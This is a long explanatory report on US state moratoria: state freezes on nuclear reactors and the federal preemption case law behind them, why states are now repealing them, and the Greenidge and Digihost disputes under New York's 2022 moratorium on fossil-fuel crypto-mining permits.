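His practical argument was that if states had to ignore the special dangers of nuclear power, only the utility that wants to build the plant would be left to compare its risks with those of the alternatives. The NRC judges whether a reactor is safe enough to license, but it doesn't compare the reactor with a coal plant or with using less electricity. A state that can't consider those dangers can't make the full comparison either.

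Blackmun also noticed a weakness in the majority's concern about federal goals. A moratorium hinders nuclear power equally whatever the legislators' motives, so if Congress wanted reactors built in California, a freeze for economic reasons should be as objectionable as one for safety reasons. The majority could point to section 274(k), which does sort state rules by their "purposes", but White had read that provision as limiting only the effect of section 274 itself. Blackmun's position is simpler and would have spared later courts a good deal of trouble. But it would also have let a state overrule the NRC's safety judgment by banning plants, though not by regulating them, and the other seven justices were not willing to go that far.

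### Vermont looks for another word

Vermont's experience showed that declaring an economic purpose gives a state little protection when the rest of the record contradicts it. The state's only nuclear plant, Vermont Yankee, opened in 1972 with a 40-year federal license due to expire in March 2012. Entergy, an out-of-state power company, bought the plant in 2002 and later applied to the NRC to run it for another 20 years.

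Vermont's legislature passed two laws that made the future of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant depend on its approval. Act 74, in 2005, barred the storage of used fuel produced after the plant's original license expired unless legislators approved it. Act 160, in 2006, required their approval for the plant to keep operating after that date. The stated aims were to promote a diverse energy supply and allow time to look for cheaper alternatives. In 2010, after the plant's owner, Entergy, disclosed a leak of radioactive tritium, a bill to let the plant continue failed in the state Senate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still renewed the license in March 2011, and Entergy sued the following month.

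The federal trial judge looked beyond the text of the statutes. Because Vermont's legislature keeps few formal records, he reviewed many hours of audiotape from committee meetings and floor debates. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (FindLaw), a state official told the Senate Finance Committee that federal law preempted safety regulation, and the chair replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." One legislator said that members "carefully don't use that word here". During work on the earlier bill, an official suggested that a representative call his concern an "aesthetic issue", and another representative was pleased that the findings had been "emasculated and sanitized".

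In August 2013 the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers Vermont, held that the Atomic Energy Act preempted both laws. The court would not "blindly accept" a legislature's stated purpose, and it found that the laws could not achieve their stated aims. Vermont Yankee sold its power on the wholesale market, so Vermont's utilities could already buy from cheaper or greener plants elsewhere, and closing this one would give them no new choices. The state had itself approved purchases from a nuclear plant in New Hampshire in 2011.

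This market was the main difference from California in the 1970s, when a utility usually owned its power plants and sold to customers who had no other supplier. The utility could add a reactor's extra costs to those customers' bills, so California's worry was plausible. Vermont was trying to protect its customers from costs that a company like Entergy would mostly have to bear.

Vermont's new laws also prevented anyone from reviewing its decision. Owners could appeal a ruling by the state's utility board to the Vermont Supreme Court, but under the new laws the plant would close if legislators did nothing, and nobody can appeal a legislature's inaction. Some of the state's safety demands, such as rules on the spacing of fuel casks, were in a side agreement in which Entergy had waived its right to argue preemption. The judges treated all this as part of an effort to avoid the 1983 ruling.

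The Second Circuit did not require every legislator to have had the wrong motive. It admitted that the Supreme Court had never explained how much concern about safety is too much, but it thought that Vermont's record would fail "any conceivable standard". Its reading matched the Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2011), which had advised Congress two years earlier that a court has to consider a state nuclear law's purpose as well as its effect.

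### Virginia, where the motive did not matter

The Supreme Court returned to the question in a case about uranium mining. In the late 1970s, prospectors found the country's largest known uranium deposit under Coles Hill, Virginia. The state imposed a one-year moratorium on mining in 1982, saying it wanted rules to protect "the health and safety of the public", and then turned it into a lasting ban. A company that wanted to mine the deposit sued, arguing that Virginia's real target was the later stages of production, which the NRC regulates. In those stages, mills crush the ore and leave radioactive waste called tailings.

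In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), Virginia had not disputed the claim about its motive at this stage, so the U.S. Supreme Court could decide whether motive mattered. Six of the nine justices sided with the state, but they did not agree on why. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of them, said that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC no power over mining on private land, and Virginia had regulated only mining, so he saw no reason to search for a hidden purpose.

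Gorsuch also argued that such searches do harm because they would encourage legislators to "resort to secrecy and subterfuge" instead of debating openly. As The Regulatory Review summarizes his argument, courts could uphold one law and strike down an identical one only because a legislator in one state had admitted to the wrong motive. His point about secrecy is illustrated by Vermont's hearings, where some legislators stopped stating their real reasons once they had learned which reasons the 1983 decision allowed them to give.

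Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two others in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren*, argued that ignoring motive would make evasion easy. He wrote that a state could defeat federal safety policy as long as it was not "boneheaded enough" to put its real purpose in the statute. It could, for example, keep a county from providing fire protection to a nuclear site, or make the site's shareholders personally liable for its debts, and he said states had already tried such things. He also wrote that the 1983 Court had called it "necessary" to look for a reason other than safety, and that Virginia had offered none.

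Gorsuch was right that looking for motives rewards legislators who hide them well, and Roberts that refusing to look rewards states that regulate one thing in order to stop another. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three, agreed with Gorsuch that Virginia could ban mining for any reason because Congress had left mining alone, but she would not join his general attack on inquiries into motive.

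The 1983 test survived for reactors. Gorsuch distinguished the California case because building nuclear plants has always been a federal matter, and Ginsburg thought the Court had been right to ask about the state's purpose there. Roberts would have asked about purpose in both cases. Gorsuch's reasoning could one day be used against the test, though, and Ginsburg and Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the dissent, have since left the Court.

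The difference affects what officials can say without legal risk. After the ruling, Virginia's attorney general, Mark Herring, said that his state could refuse "a risky, potentially dangerous activity", according to Route Fifty's *State's Ban on Uranium Mining Upheld by U.S. Supreme Court* (2019). A legislator who used those words to explain a vote to freeze new reactors would give evidence to anyone challenging the freeze in court.

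### Writing a freeze that survives

A legislature that wants to freeze new reactors therefore needs to put an economic reason on the record before it votes. California did this in a committee report that described a specific way customers could lose money. Vermont also wrote down economic reasons, but they didn't fit its electricity market, and the tapes contradicted them. A stated purpose seems to protect a law when the law could plausibly serve it and there is little evidence of another purpose.

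The terms of the freeze also mattered. Section 25524.2 left the safety of disposal to federal regulators, and White stressed that it did not regulate the construction or operation of a plant, which no state could do even for economic reasons. A condition requiring California's own officials to decide whether nuclear waste was safe enough would probably have failed.

This limits how California can change its moratorium now. The state can't make lifting the freeze depend on its own judgment of whether spent fuel can stay safely in casks beside the reactor, which would be the obvious reform. Legislators could instead set a financial condition, such as requiring a developer to show what decades of storage would cost and who would pay, but a court could examine the new legislative record. The economic case may also be harder to make than in 1976, because a company could now build a reactor to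 sell power on the wholesale market at its own shareholders' risk.

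## Did nuclear moratoria stop reactors, and why are states repealing them?

American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors when the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium in 1983. After 1978 they ordered none for about thirty years, whether or not their state had a moratorium. Hardly anybody wanted to build in that period, so it is hard to tell how much construction the moratoria prevented.

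### The four forms

Minnesota has the simplest kind of moratorium, an outright ban. Since 1994 its utility regulator "may not issue a certificate of need" for a new nuclear plant. Lovell (2006), in *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants*, compared the laws of 20 states for Wisconsin's legislature and found no other ban as complete. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, describes Minnesota as waiting for a permanent waste site, but the ban has no such condition, so legislators would still have to vote to lift the ban if a repository opened.

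Hawaii's legislature must approve any nuclear plant. Rhode Island and Vermont have similar rules, but Hawaii's is harder to satisfy because the state constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

Under a 1982 Massachusetts law, nobody can build a nuclear plant in the state unless voters approve it in a statewide ballot. Both houses of the legislature must also certify that there is a federally approved way to dispose of the waste permanently, and that there are plans for emergencies and for dismantling the plant.

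Other states froze construction until the waste problem was solved, and some set much stricter conditions than others. California, Connecticut, Illinois and Kentucky required only an approved waste disposal technology. West Virginia required a repository that had been operating for 24 months. Wisconsin would have accepted a repository in a foreign country, but its regulator also had to find that the plant made economic sense for customers. Oregon requires both a licensed repository and a statewide vote.

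Counts of state nuclear moratoria vary because people define them differently. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) lists 16 states that have had one, two more than the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. Lovell's count of 20 includes several that only limited which nuclear costs a utility could pass on to customers. As of late 2026, eight states still have a statewide moratorium: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Connecticut has a partial one. New York's covers only part of Long Island, where the local utility finished the Shoreham reactor in the 1980s but never ran it commercially.

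### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, utilities ordered reactors because they expected demand for electricity to keep growing by about 7% a year, as it had for decades. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand grew less than half as fast, and many utilities found that they were building plants they would not need. The plants also took longer and cost more than planned. Federal regulators changed the safety rules during construction, and high interest rates made each year of delay more expensive. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which brought more rules and turned much of the public against nuclear power. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered after 1973.

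Rhode Island passed the first moratorium in 1974. Utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between then and the 2000s, whether or not the state had a moratorium. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, cancelled eight reactors in Tennessee and Mississippi in the early 1980s, though neither state had a moratorium. California exempted four reactors from its moratorium, and their owners finished all four.

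Even states that welcome reactors have a poor record of building them since then. Georgia's two new reactors at Plant Vogtle, completed in 2024, were the first newly built in the country in more than 30 years, and they were finished years late and far over budget. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned two similar reactors in 2017 after spending billions of dollars.

The 12 states that then had restrictions on nuclear plants were home to 25 of the country's 92 reactors, or 27%, the same as their share of electricity customers. *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, puts their share of reactors at only 15% and concludes that there would probably be more reactors without the laws. But its reactor count appears to leave out Illinois, which is on its own list of restricted states and has 11 reactors, more than any other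 state. The paper's table of nuclear generation does include Illinois, and it shows that the 12 states produced 29.1% of the country's nuclear power from 2001 to 2023.

The corrected figures do not prove that the laws had no effect, because nearly all of those reactors are older than the laws. Illinois adopted its moratorium in 1987, when its last few reactors were finished or nearly finished. California, which acted early, has 9.9% of the customers and produced 3.2% of the nuclear power, but some of that gap comes from the closing of San Onofre, which the moratorium did not require.

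### What the laws did change

Sundesert is the best candidate for a reactor that a moratorium stopped. The California Legislature declined to exempt the plant in 1978, but the companies behind it might have failed to raise the money anyway. Any other reactors that moratoria stopped would be ones that nobody proposed, so they can't be counted.

The nuclear industry's troubles may also have helped cause the moratoria. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists cost overruns, delays and cancellations among the reasons states passed them. If states froze construction because the industry was already in trouble, a shortage of new reactors in those states would not show that the laws worked. The institute also names Three Mile Island as a primary catalyst. That fits some of the later laws, but Rhode Island and California acted before the 1979 accident, as did Montana and Hawaii, which adopted their measures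 in 1978.

The moratoria probably matter more now than they did in 1980, because companies are choosing reactor sites again. TerraPower and X-energy, two developers that share $2.5 billion in federal support, picked Wyoming and Texas for their first plants. Neither state has a moratorium, but both sites had other attractions. In Wyoming, a retiring coal plant needs replacing, and in Texas, the chemical company Dow wants the power. Texas has also set aside $350 million for nuclear projects. A developer with offers like these has little reason to spend years on an application in California, so that state's moratorium can deter developers from applying at all.

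### Palo Verde

California's law left the state's utilities free to own reactors in other states. Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant near Phoenix, Arizona, opened between 1986 and 1988. Southern California Edison owns 15.8% of it, the Southern California Public Power Authority 5.91% and the Los Angeles city utility 5.7%, for a total of about 27.4%.

Arizona's utilities were already planning Palo Verde when California passed its moratorium, so the law did not drive the project across the border. Nor did it discourage Californians from joining. The Southern California Public Power Authority, which buys power jointly for city utilities and an irrigation district, and Los Angeles bought their shares from the Salt River Project, an Arizona utility. The authority's share is 230 megawatts, according to its *Palo Verde*, and Los Angeles takes 67% of that. Together with the share it owns directly,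 this entitles the city to nearly a tenth of the plant's output. Los Angeles had also been a partner in Sundesert, and the Californian shares of Palo Verde together exceed the 950 megawatts planned for one Sundesert reactor.

California had frozen the building of reactors but not the use of their power. That fits badly with the economic argument that saved the law in court, which was that customers would be paying for a plant with nowhere to send its used fuel. Palo Verde had nowhere to send its fuel either, and Californians were paying for more than a quarter of it. The state's policy fits better if its main concern was to keep the plants and their waste off its own land.

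Under current plans, Palo Verde will keep running after California's last reactors, at Diablo Canyon, close. These are the only two operating nuclear plants partly owned by companies that the California Public Utilities Commission regulates, according to the commission's *What are Nuclear Electric Costs?* If Diablo Canyon closes in 2030, Californians will still use nuclear power, but all of it will come from outside the state.

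Rhode Island made the same arrangement official in 2025, when it allowed its utilities to sign long-term contracts for nuclear power but kept the rule that legislators must approve any plant in the state (Hartman, *Where states stand on nuclear*, 2026). A state can do this only if a reactor is close enough for transmission lines to reach.

### The repeals

Repeal looked unlikely for a long time. Around 2009, campaigners celebrated the failure of six attempts to overturn state bans (Electricity Forum, *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*). Dave Kraft, who ran an anti-nuclear group in Chicago, compared building reactors without a waste site to building another Sears Tower without bathrooms. Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016, and six other states, including Illinois, have since removed or loosened theirs. *State Nuclear Policies* (2025), from Gateway for Accelerated Innovation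 in Nuclear, a federal program that supports new reactors, lists most of the bills.

| State | Old rule | What changed | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Waste facility available, and plant economical for customers | Repealed in 2016 | Feasibility study ordered in 2025 |
| Kentucky | Approved disposal technology | 2017: safe storage is enough | Still no nuclear plant; program to help with site permits |
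| Montana | Statewide vote | 2021: legislature decides instead | No reactor under construction |
| West Virginia | Repository open for 24 months | Repealed in 2022 | Feasibility study |
| Connecticut | Approved disposal technology | 2022: existing Millstone site exempt; 2025: other towns can opt in by vote | No reactor under construction |
| Illinois | Approved disposal technology, or legislature's consent | 2023: reactors up to 300 megawatts allowed; 2026: any size | Construction expected to begin by 2033 |
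| New Jersey | Federally approved disposal method | April 2026: safe storage is enough | State choosing a project |

Montana's 2021 law moved the power to authorize a reactor from voters to the legislature, according to the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear. The Nuclear Energy Institute and the Energy Department both count this as a full repeal, but it is a smaller change, since Vermont's moratorium also leaves that decision to the legislature.

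Illinois repealed its moratorium in two steps. A 2023 law let developers build small reactors once state agencies had written rules for them. Legislators voted to remove the size limit in late 2025, so some lists date the repeal to that year, but Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in January 2026. He also ordered the state to plan for at least two gigawatts of new nuclear capacity.

New Jersey's moratorium was as much an accident of drafting as a deliberate policy. A 1970s coastal development law required an approved method of waste disposal before the state could permit a reactor, and no such method existed. Governor Mikie Sherrill, in the Washington Examiner's *Mikie Sherrill pares back de facto New Jersey nuclear energy moratorium*, called it a condition "that made sense then, but not today". The bill she signed on April 8, 2026 lets the state's environmental commissioner approve a plant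 based on "safe, [Nuclear Regulatory Commission]–compliant waste storage", according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026).

Repeal is still uncommon in any given year. Legislators in seven of the 12 states with restrictions tried to change them in 2025, and only Connecticut's had succeeded by December, according to the *2024-25 State Activities in Nuclear Overview* (2025) from the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear.

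### Why legislators changed their minds

States' reasons for repeal have shifted over the decade. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021) attributed the early repeals to climate goals and to jobs in towns with closing coal plants. Kentucky and West Virginia are coal states, where a reactor could employ a coal plant's workers. Data centers cannot have influenced those votes much, because the AI building boom had not yet begun.

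According to Tomich (2026), *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch*, governors of both parties are trying to keep up with demand for electricity, much of it from data centers. Democrats also want to eliminate carbon emissions from power plants, but they are struggling to add enough wind and solar as federal money for renewables dries up. Barry Rabe, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, points to the billions of dollars that the Trump administration is offering for nuclear power. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 46% of Democrats favored nuclear energy, up from 34% in 2016.

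There has also been a lot of lobbying. Researchers at Brown University read testimony and lobbying reports from seven states for the Climate and Development Lab's *Nuking Renewables?* (2026). In 2025 the groups they tracked, including utilities, business associations and unions, took 261 positions in favor of 28 pro-nuclear bills and only 7 against. Most of the opposition came from environmental groups, which raised safety concerns and argued that reactors would draw money and attention away from renewables. Testimony shows which arguments lobbyists thought would work, but those may not be the ones that changed legislators' votes.

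The repeals won't bring new reactors in time to supply most of the power for the data centers that developers want to open within a few years. Reactor construction in Illinois is due to begin by 2033, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York wants five gigawatts of new nuclear power by 2040. Demand from data centers may have changed the politics of reactors, even if new reactors meet little of it. Hochul has responded to the demand by both ordering new reactors and pausing permits for large data centers.

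There is still no repository for nuclear waste, but legislators have mostly stopped treating that as a reason to refuse a plant. In California, they now worry much less about storing used fuel than about meeting their clean energy goals, according to *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026).

### Has repeal produced a reactor?

None of the seven states appears to have a commercial power reactor under construction. New Jersey is furthest along in one sense, because Sherrill signed a second law in July 2026 that commits the state to seek at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity (World Nuclear News, *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear*, 2026). Regulators have until mid-2028 to approve a project, and the developer would then need a federal license and several years to build.

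Wisconsin and Kentucky have had the most time since repeal to show results. Wisconsin ordered a feasibility study nine years after its repeal. After Kentucky's repeal, the legislature passed nothing more on nuclear power for about five years. A working group it set up in 2023 found "no insurmountable barriers" to a plant, but nobody has started one.

One explanation, from Connecticut's study, is that the risk of cost overruns is an especially high barrier for the first reactors of a new design, particularly in states where power companies compete and cannot count on customers to cover their costs. New Hampshire, which commissioned a similar study, concluded that such reactors would do better in states with regulated utilities, which can spread construction costs over time. Lifting a moratorium does not reduce the risk of overruns, but several states have started to take on part of it through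 grants and tax credits, or by letting utilities charge customers before a plant opens.

The repeals don't prove that the moratoria never mattered. Planning and building a reactor can easily take more than a decade, so the repeals since 2021 are too recent to judge. The two older ones came when almost no American utility was ordering reactors anywhere. The repeals do show that, for most of the past ten years, the law was not developers' main obstacle.

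### How the freezes ended

No state has lifted a nuclear moratorium because its waste condition was met. The repealed laws lasted from about 26 years in West Virginia to roughly half a century in New Jersey, and the federal government never opened a repository for used power plant fuel in that time.

Kentucky and New Jersey ended their moratoria by redefining the condition for new plants. Both had required permanent disposal of nuclear waste and now accept storage, which every nuclear plant in the country already has. The waste requirement is still on the books but is effectively a formality. Kentucky's change was like New Jersey's, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. New Jersey's wording may interest California, which can't substitute its own judgment of whether storage is safe without intruding on federal authority. New Jersey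 requires storage that complies with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, which leaves that judgment largely to the commission. If the state's environmental commissioner refused a plant on the grounds that compliant storage was unsafe, New Jersey would probably face the same argument that Vermont lost.

Connecticut and Illinois began with exemptions, which let legislators test exceptions while keeping their moratoria. Illinois fully repealed its moratorium within three years, but Connecticut still makes towns vote before they can host a reactor. Wisconsin and West Virginia repealed their moratoria outright.

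Three of the remaining eight states are considering changes. California has ordered a study of its moratorium. In May 2026, Minnesota's legislature approved $500,000 for a study of new reactors, which supporters of nuclear power hope will lead to the end of the state's ban. The Massachusetts House voted in February to repeal the state's 1982 law, and legislators were still considering the repeal at the end of November, according to *Power moves and penny pinches* (Healy, 2026). Diane Turco, who directs the Cape Cod group Cape Downwinders, wants a permanent disposal site for nuclear waste before any repeal. In *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (Barnes, 2026), she asks how the government dares to repeal the law "rather than follow it".

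## How did New York's 2022 mining moratorium work, and what happened when it ran out?

Most nuclear moratoria had no end date, so they lasted until legislators rewrote them. New York's moratorium on certain crypto mines expired on November 22, 2024, two years after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. The environmental study that legislators had ordered to guide the state's next steps was a year overdue by then, and it has not led to any new rules for the industry since.

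The law grew out of a dispute over one power plant, the Greenidge Generating Station, on the shore of Seneca Lake in upstate New York. It burned coal from the 1930s until it closed in 2011. New owners converted it to natural gas and reopened it in 2017 as a 107-megawatt plant selling power to the grid. In 2019 they added Bitcoin mining machines, which took power directly from the plant instead of through the grid. Yvonne Taylor, who co-founded the local group Seneca Lake Guardian, says in Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025) that the owners had first described a plant that would run about 6% of the year, when demand was high. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, have reason to run their machines around the clock. Environmental groups feared that miners would reopen other closed fossil-fuel plants.

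### What the law froze

The moratorium, Chapter 628 of the Laws of 2022, placed two limits on the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) for two years. DEC could not issue a new air permit to a power plant that burned carbon-based fuel and supplied behind-the-meter electricity to a proof-of-work mine. It also could not renew such a plant's permit if the renewal would let the mine use more electricity (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law*, 2021).

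The law let DEC renew the permit of any plant whose mine did not grow, according to the section it added to the state's environmental code, which the New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal* reproduces. AP's *NY gov signs novel law that limits cryptomining, for now*, like many other reports, described a pause on "new and renewed" permits, which made the rule on renewals sound stricter than it was.

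The law did not cover mines that bought electricity from the public grid, whatever their size or the fuel that generated the power. Hochul pointed out that miners could also keep using hydro, wind or solar power, according to BTPM (2022), a public broadcaster in western New York. The law also allowed gas plants to supply ordinary data centers. It exempted pending applications, since it covered only those filed after it took effect.

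The law probably did not cover most of the industry's electricity use. *New York's Cryptocurrency Mining Moratorium Set a Template Others Are Watching*, an anonymous web page and so a weak source, reports that the state's later study put the mines' combined use at about 7.7 terawatt-hours a year, of which 6.1 came from the grid. If that is right, the freeze concerned the kind of mine that used about a fifth of the power.

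Some reports called the bill an outright ban on proof-of-work mining. A lawyers' note on Mondaq corrected this as soon as the Assembly had passed the bill. Industry advocates still opposed it, telling AP that the law would hold back the state's economy and that it singled out crypto. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Policy Brief on New York Cryptocurrency Mining* traced the bill to the Greenidge plant and called for a move "From Moratorium to Task Force", as its subtitle put it. Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have set up such a task force. Anna Kelles, the Assembly member who sponsored the moratorium, preferred a DEC study because the agency had more expertise and would have to involve the public.

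### How the bill lost its lifting condition

Kelles's first version, from May 2021, was much tougher. According to the history in the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A7389C* (2021), it would have frozen the operation of mining centers, which could have stopped the machines at Greenidge. The Sierra Club described it as a moratorium that would hold until a full GEIS had determined whether mining could comply with the state's climate law. The state itself could have met that condition for lifting the moratorium.

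A later version of the New York State Senate bill froze new air permits instead, so existing mines could continue. It had no end date and gave DEC no deadline for the study, so without further legislation the freeze would have been permanent.

In March 2022, sponsors settled on a version that added a two-year sunset and an exemption for applications already on file, and required a final study within one year. The Assembly passed it on April 26 and the Senate on June 2. Hochul did not sign it until November 22, so plant owners had almost six more months to apply and avoid the moratorium.

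These changes probably made the bill easier to pass, and they protected miners from a study that might never end. They also separated the moratorium from the study, so the moratorium would expire on schedule even if DEC missed its deadline for the study, a year earlier.

### Greenidge loses its permit under a different law

The moratorium did not apply to the Greenidge plant, which had inspired it. Greenidge had applied to renew its air permit in March 2021, and DEC staff denied the application on June 30, 2022, almost five months before Hochul signed the mining law. They relied on the state's 2019 Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act, which requires New York to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 and 85% below by 2050.

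Justice Vincent Dinolfo of the state trial court set out the climate law's three steps for permits in *Greenidge Generation LLC v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (2024). An agency first considers whether a permit would be inconsistent with the emissions limits or interfere with meeting them. If so, the agency must give a detailed justification for going beyond the limits, and then identify alternatives or ways to reduce the emissions.

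DEC staff thought Greenidge failed at the first step because its emissions had risen since 2016, which they blamed on mining. They also saw no justification, because the company had not shown that the grid needed the plant or that mining had any "economic or social utility for the State". Greenidge replied that it already emitted 70% less than in 1990, when it burned coal. The baseline mattered a great deal because the plant had emitted nothing between 2011 and its reopening.

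In September 2023, an administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside the agency, agreed that the permit was inconsistent with the limits. But she wanted a hearing on whether the inconsistency was justified, because DEC had never asked Greenidge for evidence of a justification. The rules had been unsettled when the company applied. In 2021, a DEC engineer had told Greenidge that the climate policy was "being formed as we speak".

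In the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC)'s *Decision* (2024), issued that May, Regional Director Dereth Glance upheld the denial without a hearing and closed the case. She reasoned that staff had to consider a justification only if they were going to grant the permit. The environmental law group Earthjustice, which represented the plant's opponents, notes in *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation's Air Permit* that she also cited the mining moratorium and its study in support of the denial. They were weak support, because the moratorium did not cover Greenidge's application and DEC had not yet written the study.

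Greenidge sued, and on November 14, 2024, eight days before the moratorium expired, Dinolfo annulled the denial. He still agreed with the state on most of the legal questions. He held that DEC can refuse a permit that conflicts with the climate limits, and that it reasonably found such a conflict here, though a reasonable official could also have found the opposite. He rejected Greenidge's claim that the department had secretly made a policy against crypto.

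DEC lost because it had refused the application without considering whether the permit was justified despite the inconsistency. Dinolfo held that the department must do so when inconsistency is the only ground for refusal. DEC's lawyers had argued that it had to look for a justification only when it was "inclined" to grant a permit, but Dinolfo found no such rule in the statute, the regulations or the department's own guidance. He sent the application back to DEC.

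Dinolfo did not decide whether federal law preempts the state's climate law in this case. Greenidge argued that its obligations to the grid under federal electricity rules conflicted with the state's demands. Dinolfo thought the answer could depend on disputed facts and that the company should have presented its full argument to DEC first. The question could come up again, because the grid operator sometimes needs plants like this one. In March 2023 the operator refused to let Greenidge shut down briefly for maintenance because it did not have enough power to cover the outage.

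Greenidge's plant ran throughout the dispute. Under New York's administrative procedure law, a permit whose holder has applied for renewal in time stays valid until the agency makes a final decision. Greenidge's permit was due to expire in September 2021, and the company was still using it four years later. This makes refusing a renewal much slower than refusing a new plant, because the applicant can keep operating during the legal dispute.

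### A mine that started during the freeze

The second case is in North Tonawanda, a small city near Buffalo. The crypto company Digihost bought a gas plant there that had seldom run, using between 0.9% and 4% of its annual capacity to supply the grid. Digihost began mining at the plant in early 2023, a few months after Hochul signed the moratorium.

The law could not stop this because the plant already had an air permit and its renewal application predated the law. A gas plant that had been idle most of the time was therefore able to start mining around the clock during a moratorium on gas-fired mining, which is nearly what the law's sponsors had set out to prevent.

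Digihost told DEC that it planned to emit 312,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024). Earthjustice says this is more than double the plant's total emissions from 2016 to 2023. After hearing complaints about noise and emissions, the city council adopted its own two-year moratorium on cryptomining in July 2024.

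In October 2025, Greenidge and Digihost, by then renamed Digi Power X, were still running on expired permits, as Zhang (2025) reports in *NY lawmakers launch effort to clamp down on crypto mining*. Democratic legislators had just proposed one bill to forbid this and another to tax mining. The moratorium had not covered either company's plant, although the two plants were at the center of the debate.

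The law may still have deterred other companies. A miner looking for an old power plant to convert in 2023 would have known that it could not get a new air permit before late 2024. In May 2024, Earthjustice's list of gas-burning mines in New York included only Greenidge and the North Tonawanda plant. That is consistent with deterrence, but also with a weak market. In April 2024 the Bitcoin network halved the reward for mining a block, as it does about every four years, and struggling miners everywhere had less reason to expand.

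### The study

The act told DEC to prepare a GEIS on all proof-of-work mining in the state, including the grid-connected mines that the freeze did not cover. DEC had to find out how many mines there were and where, how much electricity each one used and from what sources, and how they affected air, water, public health and the state's climate goals. It also had to weigh mining's social and economic harms and benefits.

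The timetable was tight. DEC had one year for the whole study, including 120 days of public comment on a draft and hearings in eight regions. That left about eight months to gather the data and write the draft, and less if staff were to consider the comments before finishing the final version.

The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) missed the November 22, 2023 deadline for its final study. It invited comments until February 9, 2024 on the draft scope, which set out what the study would cover, and published the final scope that April. The moratorium expired in November 2024. DEC released its draft study on May 21, 2025, six months after the moratorium ended and eighteen months after the final version was due.

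Comments closed on September 25, 2025. More than three years after the deadline, DEC does not appear to have issued a final version.

The draft lacked detail in places, mostly because DEC lacked information. *Cryptic No More* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that miners do not have to report how much power they use. DEC found 11 operations with relevant public data but could not confirm that they used proof-of-work. Assuming that they all did and that they all ran at full capacity, DEC estimated that they emitted about three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, a measure that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

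That figure could be too high, because mines do not always run at full capacity, or too low, because it omits any mine that left no public trace. The draft also projected that emissions from grid-connected mines would fall because the state planned to get 70% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2030. State utility regulators had already reported in 2024 that New York would probably miss that target, partly because of large new users such as crypto mines.

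Legislators asked for each mine's electricity use, and they could have avoided some of this guesswork by requiring mines to disclose it. DEC had been able to ask Greenidge how much of its power went to mining because Greenidge wanted an air permit, but it had no such leverage over a mine that simply bought power from a utility.

In the draft, DEC listed options for the state and local governments:

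- discourage or ban proof-of-work mining, through legislation or business licenses
- make mines disclose their energy sources and emissions
- require them to use power from zero-emission sources
- make them cut their demand when the grid runs short
- encourage them to reuse their waste heat

These vary widely in severity, and DEC did not turn any of them into a rule. It also said the study could inform reviews of individual mines but not replace them.

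Environmental groups liked the draft's account of energy use and emissions. In comments republished by the government watchdog Reinvent Albany (2025), 28 groups led by Earthjustice urged DEC to finish the study quickly. They also thought it had missed the most important cost, which was higher electricity rates for households and small businesses. The groups said miners sometimes paid as little as a tenth of the household price for electricity, and these other customers made up the difference. They wanted a tax on miners and an end to subsidies. DEC cannot do either on its own, since taxes need legislation and other state bodies set electricity rates.

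### Why the pause produced no rules

The design made some sense in principle. If DEC had published its final study in November 2023, legislators would have had a year, including the whole 2024 session, to read it and pass permanent rules before the moratorium ended and anyone could apply for a new gas-fired mine.

Because the study was late, the legislature had little to work with when the moratorium expired. From November 23, 2024, DEC could again approve new plants of the kind the law had frozen, subject only to the climate-law review it had applied to Greenidge, which predated the moratorium. A 2025 bill would have frozen new mining permits again, but according to BillTrack50, its enacting clause was struck out on July 16, and a New York bill cannot become law without one.

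New York had earlier paused high-volume fracking, which extracts gas by injecting fluid into rock, while DEC spent years on an environmental impact statement. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration relied on the findings to ban the practice in 2014, and legislators later put the ban into law. Supporters of the mining study had hoped for the same result. But the fracking study could take as long as it needed, because the companies had to wait for it.

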